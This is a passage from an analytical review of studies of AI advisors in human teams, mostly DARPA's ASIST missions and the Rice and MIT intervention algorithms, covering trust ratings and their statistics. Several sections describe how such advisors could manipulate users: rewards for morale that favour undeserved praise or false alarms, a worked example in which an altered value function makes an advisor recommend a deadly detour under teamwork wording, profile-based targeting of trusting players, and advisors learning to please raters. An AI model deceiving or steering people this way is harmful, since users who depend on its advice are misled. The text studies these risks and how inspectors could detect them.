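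The advisor also misinterpreted the markers. It treated a block next to a victim or a blocked room as a request for help, but players often laid blocks to share information or remind themselves of something. In one mission the advisor suggested that someone help the player in red, who had no idea what requests it meant. In another, the same message prompted a teammate to ask Red, who gave the location of a victim, and the teammate treated the victim. In a third, there was no request because Red had just forgotten to pick up an old marker, but the conversation that followed cleared up a misunderstanding before it did any damage.

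In the surveys after the missions, players trusted the human advisors much more than the agents. Pynadath and colleagues say that players distrusted all the agents, but distrusted the USC agent least. Bendell and colleagues also found that players rated AI advisors below human ones, but say the ratings were not low for the scales used. None of these analyses grades each message as right or wrong and compares the grades with what the players did, which would be necessary to know whether the players' trust was well calibrated. The least distrusted agent had the lowest-scoring teams, so trust evidently did not depend on results.

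### Before and after a message

Pynadath and colleagues tried to judge individual messages by comparing how teams behaved before and after the advisor sent one during a mission. Unanswered requests became less frequent after the lapse report in 12 of the 18 missions where the advisor sent it, but in only two of 20 missions after the best-practice reminder. In every mission, teams completed joint activities more often after cheerleading than before it.

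The result for the lapse report may only reflect regression to the mean, the tendency of an unusually bad spell to be followed by a more ordinary one. The advisor sent the report when a player was ignoring a teammate, and the teams that received it averaged 46 such events per mission, compared with 26 for teams that did not. Choosing the teams with the worst problem makes sense if the aim is to help, but some of them would probably have improved without the report.

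Suppose the number of lapses in any five-minute stretch is low, medium or high purely by chance, each a third of the time. An advisor that sends a message after every high stretch will see fewer lapses in the next stretch two times out of three, or in 12 of 18 missions on average, even if nobody reads the message. Real teams are more consistent than this, so regression would probably explain less of the result. But 12 out of 18 is weak evidence anyway, because 18 coin tosses give 12 or more heads about 12 percent of the time. The advisor also counted markers as requests, so players could have reduced ignored requests by laying fewer markers, which would have left their teammates less well informed.

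Regression to the mean cannot explain the result for the best-practice reminder, because it would have moved the numbers in the opposite direction. Pynadath and colleagues suggest that the message was irrelevant to what the teams were trying to do, since the number of unanswered requests had almost no correlation with the final score. Markers, and with them apparent requests, may also accumulate as a team explores the building. Timing may have made the cheerleading look more effective than it was. A team has to find victims before it can move any, so the period before the first congratulation was likely to be slow. A better test would withhold the message at random in half the cases where it applied.

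*TRIBE* has a similar problem. The team's conversation moved to a better cluster after 32.5 percent of the USC advisor's 80 messages and to a worse one after 20 percent. The difference of 12.5 points was the largest of any advisor, compared with 5.5 for the humans and slightly below zero for the other five agents. But the USC teams spent more time in the bad clusters, and a team in the worst cluster can only move to a better one. Gurney and Pynadath, who helped build the USC advisor, are also among the paper's authors.

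### What the six advisors told their teams

A group at the University of Central Florida (UCF) studied the messages that all six agents wrote. *Interventions by Artificial Socially Intelligent Agents in Collaborative Environments* (Bendell, Williams and colleagues, 2023) reports a total of 2,067. *The Role of Artificial Theory of Mind in Supporting Human-Agent Teaming Interactions* (Williams, Bendell and colleagues, 2023) sorts them into 14 categories. The largest was encouragement, followed by messages in which an agent openly said what a player seemed to want, need or intend. In *Artificial Social Intelligence in Action* (Williams, Bendell and colleagues, 2023), the group then correlated several categories with the teams' scores in their second mission. A correlation runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means no linear relationship.

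| Kind of message | Example | Share of all messages | Correlation with mission score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encouragement | "Keep going! Do your best teamwork." | 30.2% | −0.24 |
| Statement about a player's mind | "It seems you need some help" | 14.5% | −0.29 |
| Mission status | The number of minutes left | 6.5% | 0.25 |
| Information | A victim nearby is ready to be moved | 3.2% | 0.32 |

The correlation for statements about a player's mind is based on the number of messages, while the other correlations are based on each category's share of the messages a team received. When Williams and colleagues used the share for these statements too, the correlation shrank to −0.08, which is indistinguishable from zero. So there is little evidence that telling players what they seemed to be thinking was harmful in itself.

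The result for encouragement is more plausible as a real effect. In one mission, an agent sent "Keep going! Do your best teamwork" 38 times in 15 minutes and congratulated the team 11 times on adapting its behavior. Players received one of these messages about every 18 seconds while they were trying to talk to each other. Williams and colleagues suggest that such messages may have distracted players or seemed irrelevant to them.

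Still, none of these correlations establishes causation. An agent may send more encouragement to a team because the team is doing badly. Shares also add up to 100 percent, so a team that gets a larger share of encouragement gets a smaller share of everything else. The benefit of information and the harm of encouragement could therefore partly be one effect counted twice.

Bendell and colleagues also analyzed each agent separately, which matters because some sent a lot of encouragement and others sent none. Teams with the USC advisor tended to score higher when status updates made up a larger share of its messages (0.57), and to rescue fewer critical victims when encouragement made up a larger share (−0.61). These figures come from many comparisons, with about 14 teams per agent, and Bendell and colleagues warn that some are likely to be false positives.

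### Which teams gained

The most favorable result for the AI advisors concerns weak teams. Bendell and colleagues had profiled each player on two kinds of potential. Taskwork potential combined sense of direction, gaming experience and a test of game skills. Teamwork potential combined skill at reading mental states, a tendency to take the lead socially, and a liking for working in groups. They rated a player high on either kind if the player scored above the median on at least two of its three measures, and they classified each team by the rating of the majority of its players.

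They then compared teams that were low on both kinds of potential with teams that were high on both. Low-potential teams scored better with an AI advisor than with none, and gained about as much from it as from a human one. High-potential teams did best with a human advisor, and an AI advisor may have made them worse. Averaged over both groups, the type of advisor made no significant difference to the mission score, but teams without an advisor were less safe, losing more time to players being trapped in collapsing rooms.

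The gain for weak teams was measured against very few unadvised ones. Only about half of the 113 teams belonged to the two extreme groups. If the 15 unadvised teams split in the same way, about seven were in the comparison, and perhaps three or four of those were low-potential. One unusually bad team could have changed their average a lot. The analysis also pools six agents that behaved very differently.

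Teams with low taskwork but high teamwork potential rated the AI advisors as the most reasonable, although they had the lowest mission scores. Their members liked working with others but were not very good at the game. They may have valued the advice because they needed it most, but they were probably also the least able to tell when it was wrong. That would make them good first targets for an advisor designed to mislead people, and it could identify them from the profiles that the UCF group supplied to the agents.

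### Whether the task needed theory of mind

Gurney objects that missions across the ASIST program hardly required theory of mind, and this objection applies to all six advisors. Working out what others believe helps only when people have different information and simpler reasoning is not enough.

The designers of the third study did give the players different information. But a player could pass it on in seconds by speaking or laying a marker, so an advisor that worked out who was missing what would often have been too late. The result for the human advisors fits this explanation, since people already have a theory of mind and yet these advisors did not significantly improve the scores. The status updates fit it as well, since an agent can report how much time is left without modeling anyone's beliefs. But telling a player about a nearby victim is useful only if the player has not noticed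 the victim, and judging that requires a guess about what the player knows. Gurney also accepts that the agents made valuable contributions, but objects to crediting these to theory of mind.

If Gurney is right, claims that the agents helped need more care than they have received. *Enhancing Human-AI Collaboration*, the UCF group's account for general readers, attributes weak teams' gains to agents "equipped with social intelligence". To show that social intelligence caused the gains, the experimenters would have had to run the same agents with and without their models of the players. Bendell and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot say what effect even the profiles had, because every agent had access to them.

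The same difficulty applies to claims about danger. The agents were designed to help, and players could check a message they doubted by looking into the room or asking a teammate. The absence of successful deception in this study therefore does not show that an advisor would be safe if its users depended on it for facts they could not check. The low scores of heavily encouraged teams also do not show that a machine can exploit a model of someone's mind, because an agent can repeat the same sentence 38 times without one.

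### A reward for morale

*Simulating Teams with LLM Agents* (2025), which reuses data from ASIST, describes the agents' advice as aimed at the team's state, such as its motivation, at processes such as coordination, and at results such as the score. The USC advisor's reward went up when the advisor estimated that the team was calmer, more confident, better coordinated or more attentive. The reward did not account for the score or for whether the advisor's messages were true. If the model predicts that praise raises confidence, the advisor gets the same reward for undeserved praise as for deserved praise, so this kind of reward gives the advisor an incentive to manipulate the team.

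The USC advisor's messages were fairly honest because it chose them from a short list with conditions attached. It could congratulate a player only when its data showed that the player had moved a victim. This protection would disappear if someone gave the same reward to a language model that writes its own messages.

In the case of the forgotten marker, the advisor referred to a request that did not exist, and this false message improved the team's coordination. An agent that learned from many such cases could learn to raise false alarms to get people to talk. The USC advisor could not learn this during the study because its designers had fixed the weights, but Pynadath and colleagues propose to refine the diagram with the data they collected. The safety of doing so depends on whether they also record which messages were mistaken.

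The lapse report needs more scrutiny than the praise. It puts social pressure on a player by reporting a failure to respond. If the failure is real and the report is made openly, this would not be manipulation under Carroll and colleagues' definition. But the agent confused markers with requests, so it may have reported some players for ignoring requests that nobody had made.

Rewarding the advisor for the mission score instead would not solve the problem, since a lie that sends the medic to the right room also raises the score. But the team is at least trying to raise its score, whereas players may not want a machine to manage their mood. With either reward, the advisor would need a separate rule against false statements, and someone would have to be able to check whether it follows that rule.

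People outside the missions can check much of how the agents worked. The designers wrote the USC advisor's reward and assumptions by hand, so an inspector can read them, and the messages of all six agents are in a public dataset. The players had much less information. A message congratulating them gave no sign that the advisor's model of their team drew on a questionnaire about anxiety. The UCF group read the messages only after the missions, when the team that received the same encouragement 38 times had already seen every repetition.

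## Deciding when to interrupt a team: two intervention algorithms

Some ASIST agents sent so many messages that they may have distracted the players. Researchers at Rice University and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) have built advisors that infer what each teammate intends and stay silent unless a message is likely to help enough to justify the interruption.

The military paid for only part of this work. DARPA's ASIST program partly funded the MIT system. The first Rice system had a grant from the National Science Foundation, a civilian agency, and the Army Research Office partly supported its lead author, Sangwon Seo. The paper on its successor, Socratic, acknowledges only the National Science Foundation, so the human experiments described below are evidence from civilian-funded research. The civilian and military work are not completely separate, however. *AI-Assisted Human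 Teamwork* (Seo, 2024), which summarizes the doctoral research behind the first system, credits the Army and mentions that training data had already been collected from people.

### Learning where a teammate is heading

*Automated Task-Time Interventions to Improve Teamwork using Imitation Learning* (Seo, Han and Unhelkar, 2023) uses a flood rescue to illustrate the problem. A police car and a fire truck have 30 time steps to rescue seven people. Either vehicle alone can rescue the one person at city hall and the two at a campsite. The other four are in a mall behind two broken bridges, and repairing a bridge takes both vehicles. The crews can't talk, and they see each other only at close range or at landmarks. If each crew goes to a different bridge, neither crew can reach the mall.

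The Rice advisor, called TIC, receives the full state of the map but not the crews' intents, meaning the sites they plan to visit next. The designers supply the list of possible sites. TIC learns from recordings of earlier missions, some labelled with the crews' intents, how likely a crew is to take each action given its situation and intent, and how likely it is to change its intent. Unlike ordinary inverse planning, TIC does not have to assume that people act rationally, because it learns from what teams did.

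During a mission, TIC updates its estimate at every step. In an invented example, it starts with a 50 percent probability that the fire crew is heading for bridge 1 and 50 percent for bridge 2. The truck then turns east. In the recordings, crews turned east here 80 percent of the time when heading for bridge 1 and 20 percent of the time when heading for bridge 2, so the probability of bridge 1 rises to 80 percent. Crews in this example switch bridges in one step out of ten, which lowers the probability to 74 percent before the next observation. A second eastward move raises it to 92 percent.

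Seo and colleagues tested TIC only on simulated teams. It inferred intents correctly more than 80 percent of the time in the flood task and a box-moving task, and about 60 percent of the time in two others. The researchers think it had too little training data for those two.

### The rule for sending a message

TIC then estimates how well the intents fit together. It calculates g(x|s), the total reward the team can expect from situation s if its members hold the combination of intents x. The best available combination is x\*. The advisor recommends x\* if

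g(x\*|s) − g(x|s) > c + δ

The left side is the benefit of getting everyone to adopt the best plan. The cost of an interruption is c, and δ is an extra margin that prevents messages with only a small benefit. The designers choose δ by trying different values in simulation.

In the box-moving task Movers, two teammates called Alice and Rob have to carry three boxes to a truck. Each box is too heavy for one of them, and they can't talk or see far. Their score is 150 minus the number of time steps they take. Socratic uses δ = 5 and c = 1 here, because reading a message takes about one step. Suppose Alice is walking toward box 1 and Rob toward box 3. The model predicts a score of 80 if nobody intervenes and 90 if both go to box 3. The benefit is 10, which is more than c + δ = 6, so the advisor recommends box 3. If Alice were about to notice the problem herself, the predicted score without a message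 might be 86. The benefit would then be only 4, and the advisor would send nothing, even though a message would probably help a little.

In the flood task, c is 0 and δ is 0.1, so a predicted gain of just over a tenth of a person rescued is enough to trigger an intervention. Seo, Han and colleagues (2025) justify this in *Socratic* by arguing that small delays are acceptable if they help a rescue.

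The rule treats the most likely intents as if they were certain. Suppose there is a 55 percent chance that Alice is heading for box 1 and a 45 percent chance that she is already heading for box 3 with Rob. The rule still gives a benefit of 10, but the expected benefit is only 5.5, which is below the threshold. In the 2023 simulations, Seo and colleagues also tried a version that stays silent when its best guess is too uncertain, and another that weighs all possible intents when deciding. No version was consistently best. TIC improved the teams' results with relatively few messages, but its simulated teammates always did what it recommended.

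### Socratic's two experiments with people

In the first experiment, 40 people played Movers and the flood task, each with a robot teammate, to supply training data. They labeled their intended destination by clicking on it, and the software prompted them if they had not clicked for five time steps. Afterward they watched a replay and corrected any wrong labels. This gave 160 recordings per task, but Seo and colleagues trained Socratic on only 30 percent of the labels, since labels would be scarce in practice.

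In the second experiment, Seo and colleagues randomly assigned people to play with or without Socratic. They analyzed data from 30 people in each group, out of the 61 who finished. Everyone again played with a robot and completed one practice trial and three test trials of each task. When Socratic intervened, the game paused and a speech balloon showed a recommended destination. The player had to click "Confirm" to continue but could ignore the advice.

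| | Movers | Flood |
|---|---|---|
| Average score without Socratic | 78.6 | 5.3 |
| Average score with Socratic, minus the cost of its interventions | 90.8 | 6.1 |
| Average number of interventions | 3.9 | 2.3 |
| Average rating of Socratic, from 1 to 5 | 3.81 | 3.28 |

Scores were about 15 percent higher with Socratic in both tasks. This is a much clearer benefit than the ASIST advisors produced, but the tasks were much better suited to an advisor. ASIST players could clear up misunderstandings by talking, while these players could not talk. Socratic also received the full map, of which each player saw only a part. The experiment had no group that simply saw the robot's position on the screen, so it can't show how much of the gain came from inferring intent and how much from having a better view.

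The statistical evidence is stronger for Movers than for the flood task. Seo and colleagues report p-values below 0.001 for Movers and below 0.01 for the flood task, apparently calculated as if each group's 90 test trials were independent. But trials by the same person tend to be similar. In the worst case, where each person's three trials are always identical, the flood result would have a p-value of about 0.06, just above the usual 0.05 threshold. Socratic's model of players was also less accurate in the flood task. Given an intent, its simulated player completed the intended step 58 percent of the time, compared with 79 percent in Movers.

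The ratings average the answers to six survey statements, only one of which was about whether Socratic was trustworthy. The others covered whether the player had generally followed its suggestions, and whether it was intelligent, effective, timely and good for the flow of the game. In the flood task, positive answers outnumbered negative ones on every statement except timeliness, and one participant complained that a late suggestion had wasted "a few moves".

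These ratings are weak evidence about trust calibration. Seo and colleagues do not report how often players complied or how often the advice was wrong, and they never tested whether players would reject deliberately bad advice. Socratic's software assumes a 90 percent chance that a player accepts each recommendation, but the designers chose that figure themselves. Ratings may have been lower in the flood task because players noticed the weaker model, or just because they found the task harder. Seo and colleagues leave how to calibrate trust in AI coaches to future work.

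### Tracking what teammates believe about the plan

The MIT work models beliefs as well as intentions. It began with EPike, a DARPA-funded robot teammate described in *Adaptation and Communication in Human-Robot Teaming to Handle Discrepancies in Agents' Beliefs* (Zhang and Williams, 2023). In the paper's example, a robot fetches a mug or a glass while a human fetches coffee or juice. Coffee has to go in the mug and juice in the glass, but the human thinks any drink can go in any container.

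EPike represents this as two possible worlds, one with the restriction and one without it. It records which world each agent finds more plausible and which world each thinks the other finds more plausible. If the robot explains the restriction and the human trusts the explanation, the human rules out the world without the restriction.

EPike then simulates what might happen over the next three physical actions and gives each option a score between 0 and 1. To discourage unnecessary talk, it multiplies the score by 0.9 for an explanation or a question and by 0.85 for announcing an intent. If the robot can wait for the human to choose a drink and then fetch the right container, it doesn't need to speak. But suppose the robot has to go first and takes the mug, and the human is equally likely to take coffee or juice. If there is no later chance to explain, silence scores 0.5, announcing "coffee"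 scores 0.85, and explaining the restriction scores 0.9, so the robot explains.

Zhang and Williams tested EPike in pairs of software agents on breakfast tasks, word puzzles, simulated search and rescue, and randomly generated tasks. They compared it with a version that assumes everyone knows the same plan. On the random tasks, EPike always failed less often and, with enough computing time, succeeded more often. When it did not succeed, it usually had not found a good action in time and did nothing.

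The 2024 system moved this idea from a teammate to an advisor. Zhang (2024), in *Effective Teamwork Using a Theory of Mind Over Plans*, calls it TARS and describes it as a chance-constrained POMDP, which is a POMDP with a limit on the probability of failure. TARS keeps a probability for each possible combination of the team's beliefs, and intervenes only if

P(the team fails | what TARS has observed) > the chosen limit

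Suppose two rescuers are searching a building and the limit on the risk of failure is 10 percent. There is an 80 percent chance that they agree on who will search the east wing, and the mission then has a 2 percent chance of failing. There is a 20 percent chance that each thinks the other will do it, which raises the chance of failure to 70 percent. The total risk is 0.8 × 0.02 + 0.2 × 0.7, or 15.6 percent, so TARS sends a message. If one rescuer then turns toward the east wing and the chance of a misunderstanding falls to 5 percent, the total risk falls to 5.4 percent and TARS stays silent. Unlike the Rice rule, this one gives no reason to interrupt a team that is slow but almost certain to succeed.

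MIT AeroAstro's *AI assistant monitors teamwork to promote effective collaboration* describes a test of TARS in a 3D simulation of the drinks task, where a robot had to match its container to the human's choice. TARS consistently intervened by telling the robot what the human intended. Seo and colleagues noted in 2025 that nobody had yet evaluated TARS with human team members, so the MIT test does not show whether people would trust it too much or too little. TARS also needs a list of beliefs that people might hold, and it cannot yet generate new ones.

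### Why fewer messages are not necessarily honest

Limiting interventions restricts influence because each message is a chance to change what someone does. It also makes oversight easier, since a supervisor could read the two to four interventions Socratic typically made but would struggle to keep up with an advisor that sends a message every 18 seconds.

But these limits are thresholds for each message and do not cap the number of messages. If the model overestimates the benefit or the risk, the advisor will interrupt more often. The thresholds also make the advisor interrupt when a message is likely to matter most. In the flood task, one bad recommendation that sends the fire truck away from a bridge could lead to the deaths of four of the seven people.

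Socratic also influences players when it has no recommendation, and its rule does not count this influence. At those times its speech balloon displays "Keep up the good work," even if the model predicts that the team is making a mistake not worth interrupting to correct.

Like the USC advisor's reward, neither rule depends on whether a message is true, so a lie that works counts as much as a true statement. Socratic has little opportunity to lie only because it inserts a recommended action into a fixed sentence.

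EPike has a separate rule against lying. It may explain something only if it believes it, or as Zhang and Williams put it, "agents cannot lie about their belief." The rule restricts which actions the software may consider, so a high score can't override it. However, EPike may still choose which true things to mention, and it can pass on a mistaken belief. The rule for announcing an intent is weaker, since EPike only has to believe that the announced plan is possible. Anyone who can edit the software could also delete the restriction without changing the rest of the planner.

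### If the value function served someone else

The Rice rule works for any reward. Suppose both crews in the flood task are heading for bridge 1, and the model predicts that they will rescue six people, with a 50 percent chance that the person at city hall is among them. Sending the fire truck to city hall first would make that rescue certain but lower the expected total to four. Under the team's own reward, advising this has a benefit of −2, so the advisor stays silent.

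Now suppose that the person at city hall is an official, and whoever controls the advisor counts that person as ten people. The current plan is then worth 6 + 9 × 0.5 = 10.5, and the detour is worth 4 + 9 = 13. The benefit is 2.5, far above the threshold of 0.1, so the advisor recommends city hall, using Socratic's standard wording, "I've spotted a potential opportunity to enhance our teamwork". The crews could not know that the detour was likely to lead to two more deaths, because neither can see the whole map. An enemy who controlled the advisor could use the same model of the team to recommend the combination of intents with the lowest value of g.

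An advisor can serve other people's interests without being manipulative. *ProToM* (Bortoletto, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that infers agents' goals and gives them feedback to encourage actions that benefit others, and it openly states that these actions may not match the recipient's own goals. Military commanders also have the authority to put one rescue ahead of another. The flood message is manipulative because it presents somebody else's priority as a way to improve teamwork, and the crews follow it under that false impression.

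The crews could not detect this during the mission, but an inspector with the logs might. Because the Rice model is explicit, the inspector could recalculate the benefit of every message using the reward the team had agreed to, and the city hall message would stand out because its benefit is −2. The inspector would need a trustworthy copy of the model, since a tampered one could make the detour look useful. The inspector would also have to check the steps at which the advisor sent nothing. An advisor can harm a team by staying silent while the two crews drive to different bridges, and a log of its messages would not show that.

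## Trust in AI advisors on a bomb-disposal task: the fourth ASIST study

The fourth ASIST study collected ratings of AI advisors over more than a thousand missions, and ASU News calls its dataset the largest public one on human-AI teams. Thirty people rated the advisor called Socratic. The UCF group analyzed the ratings with funding from DARPA and the Army Research Office. In *Artificial social intelligence in teamwork*, Bendell, Williams and colleagues (2025) found that players' opinions of their advisor had almost nothing to do with how well their team did.

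### Bombs, tools and a shop

Teams of three searched a Minecraft landscape for bombs and tried to defuse them. Each mission began with three minutes of reconnaissance, and teams had ten minutes to work in the field. Defusing a bomb took one to three steps in a set order, each requiring a red, green or blue tool. Each tool could be used only once, and nobody could carry more than two colors.

Suppose a player with red and blue tools finds a bomb that needs red, then green, then blue. Using the red tool starts a 15-second countdown, and the bomb explodes unless a teammate with a green tool is close by. Some bombs also started fires, and others exploded if the team defused them in the wrong order. Players who took too much damage were frozen until a teammate rescued them, and the mission ended if all three were frozen.

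The team could vote at any point to go to a shop, where the clock stopped. There the players could type to each other, study their shared map and spend the team's budget on tools for as long as they liked. In the field they mostly had to rely on ready-made signals to communicate, such as a request for help or a warning about fire.

The tools forced players to depend on each other, but the shop gave them an easy way to clear up misunderstandings without an advisor. Gurney's objection that ASIST's missions hardly required theory of mind therefore partly applies to this study too.

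### RITA and ATLAS

Each team had one of two AI advisors, according to *Improving the State of the Art for Training Human-AI Teams* (Asiala, McCarthy and Huang, 2023), which described the software before its launch. Dynamic Object Language Labs built RITA with MIT, and a Carnegie Mellon University (CMU) laboratory built ATLAS. The CMU Robotics Institute had planned to train its ASIST agent to infer first one person's state of mind and then what each member of a team was thinking.

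Both advisors monitored the players' movements, disposal work and communications, but they advised only on teamwork. They pointed out gaps in the team's collective knowledge, suggested ways to keep track of the situation, and offered backup. They had no information about the landscape beyond what the players had already come across, and they could not tell anyone where to go.

Advice appeared as text on the player's screen, with a menu of replies that the advisor had prepared. Players could not answer in their own words because the designers wanted to avoid the errors of the language processing then available. The menu kept the exchange simple, but players could raise an objection only if the advisor had included it as an option.

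Neither advisor kept information about players from one mission to the next, so a veteran could get the same simple advice as a beginner. Adam Fouse of Aptima, which helped run the program, told ASU News that the AI's ability to provide the right information at the right time was "a bit limited".

### Sorting players into profiles

For the fourth study, the UCF group slightly changed the player profiles it had used in the third. The new profiles used results from five tests.

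| Kind of potential | Test | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Taskwork | Santa Barbara Sense of Direction | How well people find their way |
| Taskwork | Video Game Experience Measure | Experience and skill with games, especially Minecraft |
| Teamwork | Reading the Mind in the Eyes | How well people judge mental states from pictures of eyes |
| Teamwork | Sociable Dominance | How readily people take the lead socially |
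| Teamwork | Psychological Collectivism | How much people like working in groups |

As before, a player was rated high on taskwork or teamwork if they beat the median on at least two tests of that kind, and a team got the rating that most of its players had. This gave four groups, from low on both to high on both. For example, if one player is high only on taskwork, another is low on both, and the third is high on both, the team is high on taskwork (two players out of three) and low on teamwork (one out of three).

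The rule is stricter for taskwork than for teamwork. Without the third study's test of game skills, a player has to score above the median on both taskwork tests to count as high. If the two tests were unrelated, only a quarter of players would qualify, compared with half for teamwork. This probably helps explain why only 296 of the 1,095 teams counted as high on taskwork. The "low" group must include many players who scored above the median on one of the two tests.

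Bendell and colleagues give conflicting figures for how many of these 296 teams were also high on teamwork, either 92 or 204. Another 353 teams were high only on teamwork, and 446 were low on both.

### Ratings that did not follow the score

After each mission, players rated their team and their advisor on a seven-point scale. Bendell and colleagues averaged the ratings within each team. They then used mediation analysis to split the difference in ratings between high-potential and low-potential teams into a part accounted for by the team's score and a part that was not.

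| Rating | Kind of potential | High teams' ratings minus low teams' | Part that runs through score | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How well the team worked together | Teamwork | 0.48 | 0.17 | 35% |
| How well the team worked together | Taskwork | 0.44 | 0.30 | 67% |
| Satisfaction with the team's planning | Teamwork | 0.40 | 0.18 | 46% |
| Satisfaction with the team's planning | Taskwork | 0.42 | 0.32 | 76% |
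| The advisor improved our score | Teamwork | 0.42 | 0.03 | 8% |
| The advisor improved our score | Taskwork | 0.54 | 0.05 | 9% |
| The advisor is trustworthy | Teamwork | 0.63 | 0.05 | 7% |
| The advisor is trustworthy | Taskwork | 0.58 | 0.08 | 13% |

Teams with high taskwork potential were more satisfied with their planning, and about three quarters of the difference came from their higher scores. They also found the advisor more trustworthy, but their scores explained little of that difference. Score accounted for an additional 28 to 40 percent of the variation in players' ratings of their team, and for at most 1.3 percent of the variation in their ratings of the advisor.

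The profiles did predict the advisor ratings. The four ratings together differed significantly by teamwork potential (F(4, 1025) = 16.8, p < 0.001) and by taskwork potential (F(4, 1025) = 10.3, p < 0.001), where F compares the variation between groups with the variation within them. Teams low on both kinds rated their advisors worst. But the effects were small, with teamwork potential accounting for about 4 percent of the variation in trustworthiness ratings and taskwork potential for about 2 percent.

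### Was the trust misplaced?

Bendell and colleagues suggest that capable teams may praise an advisor even when it doesn't help. Their results seem to fit this, since the ratings depended more on who the players were than on how the mission went.

However, well-calibrated players could have produced the same pattern. Suppose RITA gives the same ten suggestions, seven of them sound, to a team of experts who score 900 points and a team of beginners who score 400. If both teams judge the advice correctly, they will give RITA the same rating, and the ratings will be unrelated to the scores. If the experts rated RITA higher just because they scored more, they would be crediting it with their own skill.

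This explanation works only if the advice made little difference to the score. Otherwise, teams that got more good advice would have scored higher, and well-calibrated players on those teams would also have rated their advisor higher. Bendell and colleagues report no large effect on performance, so the explanation is plausible. They offer a different explanation, that players did not see the advisor as part of the team and so neither credited nor blamed it for the result.

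Capable teams may have been right to give the advisor more credit for improving their score. Bendell and colleagues mention that these teams seemed to benefit most from suggestions about dividing up the work. However, they give no figures, and the third study found the opposite, that weak teams gained.

The ratings cannot answer the question because neither they nor the scores measure whether the advice was good. The four ratings were also strongly correlated (0.70 to 0.87), so players may have been expressing a general liking or dislike. The survey included a fifth statement, "I understand why the advisor made its recommendations", which is closer to what calibration requires, but Bendell and colleagues left it out of the analysis. Averaging within teams also hides disagreement. Two trusting players and one skeptic can produce the same average as three lukewarm players, but only the first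 team has a player likely to object to a bad suggestion.

Hunter, Moulange and colleagues (2024) propose a more direct test in *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills*, an academic paper from outside the defense programs. They define over-reliance as trusting AI advice when one would have decided better alone. In a reliance drill, an organization deliberately gives people flawed advice to see whether they notice. On the bomb task, an advisor could recommend a purchase that leaves the team without green tools when the map shows a bomb that needs one. A team that follows this advice is relying on the advisor too much, whatever its members write in the survey.

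### The same players again and again

Anyone could join the study online, and the software put players into teams in the order they arrived. The organizers attracted players with competitions and awards for high performers. Of the 276 people in the analysis, 233 were male, and the average age was 20. Many played once, but one person played 131 missions, 12 percent of the total.

Bendell and colleagues treat every mission as a separate team, although the same people appear repeatedly. Someone who likes AI advisors will probably say so after every mission, so the tenth rating adds much less information than the first. As a rough guide, 276 people can form only 92 teams of three without overlap. Bendell and colleagues report an F of 43.7 for the effect of teamwork potential on trustworthiness. With the same effect in 92 independent teams, F would be about 3.7, just short of the usual threshold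 for significance. For taskwork potential, F would be about 2, which is well short of it. The evidence is therefore much weaker than "p < 0.001" suggests, but these figures do not show that the effects are spurious, because the real loss of information depends on how consistent the players were.

Because some players took part in many missions, it is also hard to tell whether ratings reflect a profile or particular players. If the player with 131 missions was high on both kinds of potential and usually had similar teammates, that person could have taken part in a large share of the missions by teams that were high on both. The group's favorable ratings would then reflect that player more than people with that profile in general. A better analysis would adjust for how each player usually rates, or count each player only once.

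Practice did not steadily improve performance either. Teams playing together for the first time scored about as well as teams on their eleventh or later mission. Teams on their second to tenth mission scored 72 points lower than the first-time teams and 116 lower than the most experienced ones. Bendell and colleagues suggest that some players used early missions to test the system. A team's first mission together could also include people who had each played dozens of times with others.

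The repeated missions could still be useful for studying trust, because someone who has worked with an advisor 50 times has had many chances to learn when it is wrong. The data could show whether that person's ratings became more accurate. Bendell and colleagues leave how ratings change across missions to future research.

### No unadvised teams and no measure of compliance

It is hard to tell from the fourth study whether the advisors helped. Asiala and colleagues say every team had RITA or ATLAS, and they mention no group without an advisor. Bendell and colleagues report no clear benefit over "what might be expected from human-only teams", which is an expectation rather than a control group. They also combine RITA and ATLAS in their results. Comparing the two would be a simple first test of whether players' trust was well calibrated, because if one advisor gave better advice, players should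 have trusted it more.

Jalal-Kamali and colleagues used the same data in *TRIBE* to predict scores from conversation. They analyzed 231 missions by 30 teams and sorted them into six clusters by what the players typed in the shop. The best cluster averaged 941 points and the worst 402. The clusters explained 44 percent of the variation in score, compared with 18.5 percent in the third study. *TRIBE* did not compare advised and unadvised teams on this task.

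Neither paper measures compliance, although the data might make it possible. The software recorded the advisors' messages and the players' actions, with observations every few hundred milliseconds. If ATLAS suggested that a player share the work more evenly, a researcher could check whether the player did so in the next few minutes, and whether the suggestion was good given the tools and bombs the team had. The menu replies are a poorer measure, since a player may click "OK" just to clear the screen.

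### What a profile adds to the risk of manipulation

An agent has to observe a player for a while before it can infer much about their beliefs from their behavior. A player's profile is available before the mission starts, and in this study it gave some indication of who would trust the advisor.

Teamwork potential only weakly indicated how much a team would trust its advisor. If the ratings are roughly bell-shaped, a randomly chosen team with high teamwork potential would rate its advisor as more trustworthy than a low-potential team would about 61 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance. The pattern may also not carry over to other tasks. In the third study, the teams that found the AI advisors most reasonable were good at teamwork but weak at the game, while in this study the teams that were high on both gave the best ratings. High teamwork potential went with favorable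 ratings in both studies, so it might be a more dependable sign than skill at the game.

A well-meaning designer could use this prediction to correct misplaced trust. The advisor could explain its reasons more fully to teams likely to dismiss it, and give teams likely to trust it a reminder to check the map first. Someone who wanted to mislead the players could use the same prediction to choose which team to send a false message. If the advisor also read the conversations in the shop, it could estimate which teams were heading for a low score and might welcome any help. However, a favorable rating does not show that a team will follow advice, let alone bad advice.

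Research on computer attackers gives some idea of how well such targeting works. IARPA, which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, has published results from an experiment that tried to exploit loss aversion, people's tendency to fight harder to keep something than to gain it. The experimenters let attackers break into a computer easily and then threatened their access, to make them waste effort defending it. They also examined how susceptibility to this bias related to personality and demographics, and they report that their measurements detected differences in susceptibility. In another IARPA experiment, decoys meant to steer attackers toward particular choices had a limited effect overall but significantly changed some decisions.

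An advisor might also become manipulative without anyone intending it. Bendell and colleagues recommend that future advisors assess a team's traits during the mission and adapt to them, partly because this could make people value the advisor more. If designers reward an advisor for good ratings, that reward will favor learning what each kind of player likes to hear. The fourth study suggests that an advisor could raise its ratings this way without improving the team's score.

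Players would find this hard to notice, because each sees only the message written for their own profile. An inspector could replay the same mission to the advisor with different profiles and compare the messages. The advisor could reasonably give a beginner a longer explanation than an expert. But if it told one team that the nearest bomb needed a green tool and the other that it needed a blue one, the inspector would know that at least one of the messages was false.

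## Trust through explanation and through similarity: the reconnaissance robot and In the Moment

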